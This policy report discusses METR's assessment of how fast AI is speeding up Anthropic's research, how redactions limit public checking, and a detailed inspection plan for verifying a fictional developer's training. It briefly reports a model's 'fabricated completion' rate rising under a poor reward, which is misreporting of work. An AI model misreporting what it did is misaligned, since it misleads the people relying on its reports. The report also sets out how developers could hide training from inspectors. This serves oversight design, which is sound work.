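METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

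*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what it saw, which included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

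METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate very uncertain and said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has exactly doubled and the causes add up, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

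Readers can examine only one part of the evidence, a capability index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

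Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It disclosed both at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

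Readers who trust METR can accept that the rate has roughly doubled, but others have only the benchmark estimates, which range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. There is even less public evidence about the future. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions was that no bottleneck to further acceleration had been observed, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

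Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that other companies could use them to go faster. That is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, from which a rival might learn which areas of research are producing results. However, Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve only a month later. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's redacted evidence included that curve, but Anthropic evidently decides case by case, and its view of what is too sensitive can change quickly.

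Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, and a summary of redactions would not normally mention the check. Readers know about it only because METR disclosed it. An inspector's report should therefore list refused requests and abandoned checks as well as redactions.

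### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had issued the report in August, and METR had also read the private version.

In the public version, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor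 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

These numbers and METR's main finding measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared the company's current progress with its past progress.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but someone who read only it could reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for accelerated research. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed that threshold.

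Readers can usually see where a company has redacted text, but not where it has worded a sentence less precisely in public than in private. A company can also leave evidence out from the start. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet relied heavily on evidence that was not public. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

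Counting redactions would therefore miss both problems. A better test is whether someone who reads only the public version would reach the same conclusion as someone who reads the full version. An inspecting authority could try this before publication by giving one staff member the public version and another the full version.

### The negotiations over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, both familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Another person, familiar with past dealings with the companies, said that what they consider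 crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Two days after that report, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as "compute or training information", was commercially sensitive. It would instead give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR would publish the results of its own risk assessments. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

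Anthropic could argue that this is consistent with Amodei's promise, because METR chose its own methods and wrote its own conclusions, and the company only removed confidential facts. METR did say it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. But a company that decides which facts are secret also decides which conclusions the public can check. Evaluators may also hesitate to object to redactions, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

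The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, but the developer may lose its right to sell a product if it fails a compliance inspection. The developer should be able to propose redactions, but someone else should make the final decision.

### Six rules for publication

Here is what a member of the public could conclude from a favourable report under each of six possible rules.

| Rule | What the reader can conclude | What the reader cannot tell |
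|---|---|---|
| Developer veto | The developer allowed this report to appear | What it removed, and how many other reports it blocked |
| Veto with a published redaction summary | Whether evidence is missing and whether the verdict depends on it | Whether the missing evidence really supports the verdict |
| Neutral arbiter | An outsider considered each redaction justified | The same, though with more reason for trust |
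| Full copy for a regulator | Officials can check the evidence and act on it | Whether they have done so |
| Delayed release | The verdict now, and the evidence later | Whether the verdict is sound while it still matters |
| Bare pass or fail certificate | The inspector accepted the stated claim | How thorough the check was, or how close the result |

#### Veto and redaction summary

A developer's veto over publication does little harm if the developer doesn't use it and the inspector is allowed to say that it wasn't used. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work.

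If developers can veto reports about themselves, the published reports can mislead as a group even when each one is accurate. Suppose inspectors examine 20 developers and find that four broke the rule. If those four block their reports, the public sees only the 16 favourable ones, which together suggest that everyone complied.

METR accepted a similar risk in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any company could have left without the public knowing that it had taken part, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). The companies could redact claims from METR's private reports on them, but had no right to approve the final public report. Letting companies leave unannounced may be reasonable when they have to be persuaded to volunteer. In a compulsory inspection, the authority should publish the name of every developer it inspects and a date by which it will announce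 the result.

Redaction summaries take little effort to write and can be very informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of that pilot, states in one sentence that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The equivalent statement in METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives readers much more reason for caution. Because a description of a redaction can leak a secret, the two sides should agree on a short list of labels before the inspection, such as "reward code" or "training tasks".

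#### Arbiter and regulator

METR has also done part of an arbiter's job. It read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) commented on redactions again in March, after reading an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR isn't fully neutral, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation for future work. The technical referee who settles the fictional developer's disputes about access could also settle its disputes about publication.

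The referee would ask whether a passage would save a competitor real work and whether the verdict depends on it. A passage that would save real work can be removed if the verdict doesn't depend on it, and a passage with little value to a competitor should stay. If a passage would save real work and the verdict does depend on it, the inspector should try a less specific version. If no such version supports the verdict, the inspector gives the passage only to the regulator and states in the public report that the verdict depends on the withheld passage.

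Giving the regulator a full copy lets it use its legal powers to act on evidence that the public can't see. METR suggested in June 2025 that companies could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary by PulseAugur. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted METR report on Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary. The differences between European and American rules show that regulators don't automatically get more than the public. Officials could read the most sensitive pages at the developer's office, which would leave less for hackers to steal.

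#### Delay and certificate

Delayed release works best for secrets that go out of date. About 13% of a secret's value is left after a year, on the assumption used earlier for job bans. The inspector can commit to the full report at the beginning by publishing a salted hash of it. Training environments would need a later release date.

A long delay does more harm when progress is faster. At the rate METR estimated, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, so a report published after a year may describe models that few people still use. But if methods also went out of date twice as fast, a six-month delay would be enough to reduce a secret's value to 13%.

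A bare certificate suits the fictional developer's claim, which is either true or false, but it would not have suited METR's study, because "twice as fast" is a matter of degree. Even a short certificate has to state its scope, since many people will read only one sentence about it. AP (2026) wrote that METR had found Anthropic to be developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. The fictional developer's certificate should therefore include the words "in the runs that the developer listed" in the same sentence as the verdict. It also has to allow for the third possible result, "unverified".

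The fictional law could combine several of these rules. The authority would publish a certificate and a redaction summary immediately, give the regulator a fuller report, and release more of the evidence after six months or a year. The referee would settle disputes, and no developer would have a veto.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose the inspectors find that the fictional developer's grader writes some results to a temporary file. If the training program copied that file into an episode before the reward, the model would receive a tool's output and the developer would have broken the rule. The inspectors find that this never happened in their tests or sample. The grader's method of catching cheats is a trade secret, so they write up the finding three times.

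The full version stays in the developer's safe, and the authority keeps a salted hash of it:

Lines 212 to 251 of the grader rerun each successful program with different numbers in the tests to catch programs that have stored the expected answers. When a program fails the rerun, the grader sets its reward to zero and writes the failed test to a temporary file. We gave the training system 20 invented answers, 12 of which stored the expected answers and caused the grader to write the file. We logged every program that opened the file, and only the grader did. None of the 300 sampled rollouts contained text from the file.

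The regulator receives this:

> The grader's check for cheating sometimes writes to a temporary file. We tested whether text from that file could reach the model before its reward. We gave the grader 20 invented answers, and 12 caused it to write the file. Only the grader opened the file, and none of the 300 sampled rollouts contained text from it. We have removed the description of how the check catches cheating, but our finding does not depend on it.

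The public version is shorter:

> In the runs the developer listed, we found no case in which a tool's output reached the model before its reward. We read 300 randomly chosen rollouts and the code that scores answers. If at least 1% of the rollouts had broken the rule, a sample of this size would have had about a 95% chance of including a violation. At the developer's request, we removed a description of its check against cheating. Our verdict does not depend on that description. We did not examine training outside the listed runs.

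A competitor that reads the public version learns only that the developer checks for cheating, which it would have assumed anyway. A member of the public can see what the verdict covers and how large the sample was, but has to trust the inspectors about the code. The regulator knows which part of the system came closest to breaking the rule and can send a second team straight to it.

The number 12 has to stay in the regulator's version, because the test would have shown nothing about where the file went if none of the invented answers had caused the grader to write it. An inspector removing every detail of the cheating check could easily have deleted that number too, leaving the regulator unable to spot a worthless test. A second inspector should therefore read the shortened version and confirm that it still supports the finding.

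If the training program had copied the file into an episode, the developer would probably ask the inspectors to remove the whole finding, because it concerns a secret part of the grader. The inspectors could hide how the check works, but the public version would have to state that a tool's output had reached the model before its reward, and in how many of the 300 sampled rollouts this happened.

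## Planning one complete inspection, with numbers

The fictional developer has finished its coding assistant and needs permission to sell it. All figures about this developer and its inspection are illustrative.

Training took 5 million chip-hours at $2 each, or $10 million. The developer divided its training records into 40,000 segments, each covering 125 chip-hours, or $250 of computing. Pretraining fills 39,400 segments, fine-tuning 150 and reinforcement learning 450, one for each training step. A segment's record holds the model's state at the start and end, the data used in between and the settings needed to repeat the work. The developer sent Merkle roots throughout the run, so it can't rewrite a segment now.

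### Who or what checks each claim

The developer declares that the assistant never received a tool's output before its reward. The inspectors can accept this only if six narrower claims are true.

| Claim | Checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After an answer begins, a rollout contains only the model's own text | Secure machine | It can search all the rollouts and then erase them |
| The segments record the training that really happened | Secure machine | Re-execution uses the whole recipe, which no inspector should see |
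| The grader uses only the answer and the tests | Two people | They may notice a route that nobody thought of when writing the checking program |
| People, or models the developer has named, wrote the fine-tuning examples | People | The evidence is in contracts, payment records and memories |
| The list of runs is complete | People, using the cluster's logs | They can follow up odd entries and visit other sites |
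| The assistant on sale is the model from the last segment | Proof | Customers and foreign regulators can check it without seeing the weights |

The secure machine is a cluster of 256 AI chips in a room with two locks.

Cryptography can't fully verify the fourth claim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves, in an idealised model of hash functions, that no zero-knowledge method covers every computation whose correctness depends on an outside source, such as human judgement. Such a method exists if the source signs each of its answers. The law could therefore require contractors to sign the examples they write. A signature would show who vouched for an example, but not whether a forbidden model helped write it.

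An ordinary computer can use the hashes to confirm that each segment starts with the weights the previous one ended with. Nguyen and colleagues omit this check from their design and warn that, without it, a trainer could commit to segments from one run and hand over the model from another.

### What re-execution costs

The search would find any tool output the developer had recorded honestly. The developer therefore has to falsify segments to hide agentic training, and re-executing a false segment gives weights that don't match the record.

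Re-executing 300 of the 40,000 segments, chosen at random, takes 0.75% of the original computing and costs $75,000. By the sampling formula, this has about a 95% chance of exposing a developer that falsified 1% of the segments. If only 0.1% are false, the inspector needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance, and re-executing them takes 7.5% of the original computing and costs $750,000.

Smaller segments would make this cheaper, because the number of samples needed depends only on the share of segments that are false. With 400,000 segments, 3,000 samples would cost $75,000. But the developer has to save the model's state at every segment boundary. For a 30-billion-parameter assistant, each saved state takes up about 420 gigabytes, including the optimizer's working data, so 40,000 of them would fill 17 petabytes.

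The authority can reduce the storage by drawing samples during the run, so that the developer can delete the rest. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the total number of draws is fixed, a developer that has seen the last one can safely fabricate everything afterwards. They suggest giving each segment the same independent chance of selection. Here, a 0.76% chance for each pretraining segment would select about 300 of them, and the developer would never know that the draws were over.

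The number of samples needed also depends on the penalty. Cankaya uses the rule that cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the gain. If a violation would earn the developer $5 million and losing its permission would cost $50 million, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it.

### Why a short burst of training matters

A small violation can still change a model a lot. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started with a 72-billion-parameter model that solved 11% of the problems on a benchmark of real software bugs. They had it attempt thousands of other tasks with tools, then fine-tuned it once on its successful attempts, in just 50 updates. That raised its score to 20%. A little over 100 rounds of agentic reinforcement learning then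 raised it to 39%. The fictional law would forbid both stages, including the first, because the model learned only from attempts selected by score.

Behaviour can change even faster. *CoHARL* (2026), a paper on training agents together with the software around them, reports a pilot in which an 8-billion-parameter model's rate of "fabricated completion" rose from 31% to 78% within ten steps. A poor reward caused this failure, so it doesn't show that ten steps can teach a useful skill. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), however, reports better tool use after "only a few training steps" on a small amount of good data.

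The table shows the chance that random sampling finds at least one false segment.

| False segments | Share of the run | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.025% | 7% | 53% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 53% | Over 99.9% |
| 400 | 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The first row is the most worrying because the developer could do all its agentic training on other machines and paste the resulting weights into the end of a single segment. Even 3,000 random samples would probably miss this.

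Targeted selection works much better. A burst of agentic training is most useful near the end of the run, where later training won't overwrite it. The inspector can therefore re-execute all 600 segments of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for $150,000, and add 300 random segments of pretraining for $75,000. Together these use 2.25% of the original computing and cost less than a third as much as 3,000 random samples. They would expose even a single false segment after pretraining, provided that exact replay works.

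To find weights pasted in during pretraining, the secure machine can measure how far the weights move in each segment during the run, and the inspector can re-execute the outlier segments. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar measurement but relied on the trainer to report it.

This plan is affordable because the later stages are short. If reinforcement learning had used half the computing, re-executing all of it would cost $5 million, and the inspector would have to choose which steps to check. *Avalon-M1* describes internal audits that searched for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score and reconstructed what the model had produced in the three best sessions in each environment. An inspector could likewise start with the steps after which the assistant's test results jumped. But a developer that guesses the criteria can avoid meeting them, so some samples should always be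 random.

None of this finds a burst that reached the assistant only through fine-tuning examples. A ten-step burst costs $2,500 at this developer's prices and takes 64 chips about 20 hours. Even if the cluster did nothing else all year, checking 150 random chip-hours would have less than a 4% chance of hitting such a run.

### From the declaration to the verdict

The inspection takes three weeks. On the first day, the secure machine searches the rollouts, finds no inserted text and starts re-executing segments. The re-execution takes about 18 days. Meanwhile, two inspectors read the grader and 300 rollouts, and two others interview staff, trace the fine-tuning examples and check the cluster's logs.

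Of the 900 re-executed segments, 896 match exactly. The four mismatches are not alarming by themselves. Peigné and colleagues' estimated rate of undetected hardware errors implies that this run would contain 50 to 500 errors, and that the 900 segments would include one to eleven of them.

According to Cankaya, a developer fails the check if a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, but a calculation that gives a different result calls for an investigation. The inspectors therefore have the machine compare intermediate results in the four segments. In three of them, the first difference is a single number in one multiplication, which suggests a faulty chip. In the fourth, the developer had recorded the wrong software version, and the segment matches once the machine uses the right one. If the gradients had differed throughout the network, starting at the first operation, the inspectors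 would have suspected that the developer had trained on something else.

The authority certifies that it found no tool output before a reward in the runs the developer listed.

| Party | What it learns | What it pays | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which records the inspectors chose, and their questions | $160,000 to $820,000 for repeatable training routines | Whether an inspector remembers something valuable |
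| Inspectors | The reward code, 300 rollouts and the sources of the examples | A year's ban on joining a rival | Small runs on unlisted machines, and unsigned examples that a hidden model wrote |
| Authority | The list of runs, the compute totals and a result for each segment | $225,000 for re-execution and about $92,000 for staff | The inspectors' reading of the grader |
| Public | The verdict, its scope and the sample sizes | Nothing directly, if a levy on developers pays | The evidence behind the verdict |

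The range for repeatable routines comes from applying Peigné and colleagues' estimate of the slowdown to this developer's training costs. The whole inspection therefore costs about $0.5 million to $1.1 million, or 5% to 11% of the cost of training. Making the training repeatable may cost more than checking it.

### The same inspection in three settings

That plan assumes the inspector is a domestic regulator that can compel answers and trusts the chips. A private auditor or a rival state would need different protections and could check less.

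| | Domestic regulator | Auditor paid by the developer | Two rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the records | The authority | A public source of random numbers | The other state, after the commitments |
| Who reads the grader | Two vetted inspectors | Two auditors whom the developer accepts | Nobody from the other state |
| Where re-execution happens | One cluster behind two locks | The same, or the developer's own cluster under observation | Three clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party |
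| Main protection for secrets | Criminal law, job bans and the locked room | Contract, insurance and a bond | Sealed machines that release only agreed results |
| Can it check for unlisted runs? | Partly, through logs and legal powers | Only at sites the developer opens | Only large ones, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Can it trace the fine-tuning examples? | Partly | Only from papers the developer supplies | No |

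#### A private auditor

A private auditor is safer for the developer's secrets in one respect, because the public can't use freedom of information laws to request the auditor's files. But the auditor's verdict is weaker, because the auditor can't force a cloud company to reveal what the developer rented, and employees face no special penalty for lying to the auditor.

The developer also has reason to buy the cheapest inspection that produces a certificate. It could stop at 300 random samples and save $150,000, but the inspection would then miss most short bursts. A published standard should therefore fix the number of samples, and the developer should pay the whole fee into escrow before the result is known. Nguyen and colleagues propose taking the random selection from a public ledger entry that appears only after the commitment, so that neither the developer nor a friendly auditor can influence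 it. The developer should also register the audit publicly beforehand, so that it can't quietly drop an unfavourable one and hire another auditor.

An honest certificate from this auditor would cover only "the records and sites that the developer made available".

#### Two rival states

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government works together with all of its companies. A signed contract or an employee's statement is then weak evidence, because the same government may have arranged both. The inspecting state can no longer verify the claim about fine-tuning examples at all. It can partly make up for not reading the grader by running it in the sealed facility and accepting only a score from it. Using three clusters also triples the cost of re-execution to $675,000, not including the building and its guards.

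The rule itself would have to change, because Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and a burst on 64 chips is far below that. A treaty could plausibly limit large agentic training runs, but neither state could verify a ban on all agentic training runs.

Another approach is to forbid training at certain sites altogether. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that ordinary use of a finished model has a property it calls compartmentalization, and that frontier training cannot have this property. It proposes protocols that test a data centre's work for compartmentalization without revealing confidential information. This approach would suit a site that only serves customers, but not one where the developer is allowed to do single-answer reinforcement learning.

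Harack and colleagues conclude that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. The result here can still be poor, because a ban on one small kind of training is much harder to verify than a limit on large runs.

### Signs that an inspection is failing

An inspection can fail by missing a violation or by leaking a secret. Each of these signs can also have an innocent cause.

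| Failure | Sign | Possible innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer left out a run | The logs show more chip-hours than the listed runs used, or more stored data than they produced | Crashed jobs and routine tests | Ask for the job record behind each large gap |
| Secrecy is hiding a violation | Nine of twelve refusals concern reinforcement learning, which used 1.1% of the computing | Reward code really is valuable | Have the referee read the refused items together |
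| The checking program is too narrow to fail anyone | It passes every developer, including on planted violations | All the developers complied, if it catches the planted ones | Plant new violations before every inspection |
| The developer blames faults for false records | Mismatches cluster in one stage | A bad batch of chips | Re-execute other work done on the same chips |
| An inspector leaked a secret | A rival adopts the method soon after a visit | Independent discovery or a departing employee | Compare details with the access log |

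The narrow program is the easiest failure to overlook, because its results look clean. Before each inspection, someone who didn't write the program should add 20 invented rollouts that break the rule in different ways. If the program catches all 20, the authority can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of violations like those. The test doesn't show whether the program would catch other kinds of tricks. *CoHARL* reports that its own audit found no access to hidden tests in the accepted code, but similarly warns that reading code can't rule out other channels.

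A rival's sudden adoption of a method is stronger evidence of a leak if the rival also copies an arbitrary detail, such as an unusual threshold that worked no better than nearby values.

### What is possible in late 2026

The authority could do much of this inspection now. Hash functions, a program that searches rollouts, a reading room, interviews and checks of the cluster's logs require no new technology. Baker and colleagues likewise think that methods relying on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that determined states could probably get around current hardware methods.

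Re-execution is less mature. *Training Witnesses* describes a system that signs a record of every update and replays about 1% of them. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, it caught nearly all data tampering large enough to poison a model, and it lengthened training of the largest model by at most 19%. But in the practical version, a disguised program on the trainer's own machine signs the records, and the researchers assume that the trainer can't forge or alter that program. An inspector facing a determined developer shouldn't rely on this. Nguyen and colleagues tested only very small networks. Neither test covered reinforcement learning on a model the size of this assistant, so the plan's 900 replays are a reasonable engineering project rather than a proven service. Scher and Thiergart judged partial re-execution in a data centre that both sides trust to be one to five years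 away.

Proving that the assistant on sale runs on the inspected weights is also close to practical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists Attestable, a system whose vendor reports proving 53 tokens a second on a single chip for an open model with 31 billion parameters. Someone would have to adapt a system like this to the developer's model.

Proofs of the training itself are still far too expensive. Xia and colleagues report that it takes two to four minutes to prove one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving the 600 segments after pretraining would cost $150 million. Such proofs could still help with small jobs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that fine-tuning used only permitted data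 and stayed within set quotas, without revealing the examples.

Rival states would have to wait longest, because they need either the unbuilt three-cluster facility or proofs that cover reinforcement learning.

A developer that expects an inspection must choose repeatable routines and start saving the model's state before training begins, even if none of this technology has arrived yet. Otherwise, the inspector will have to accept approximate matches, and a burst of ten training steps could fit inside the tolerance.
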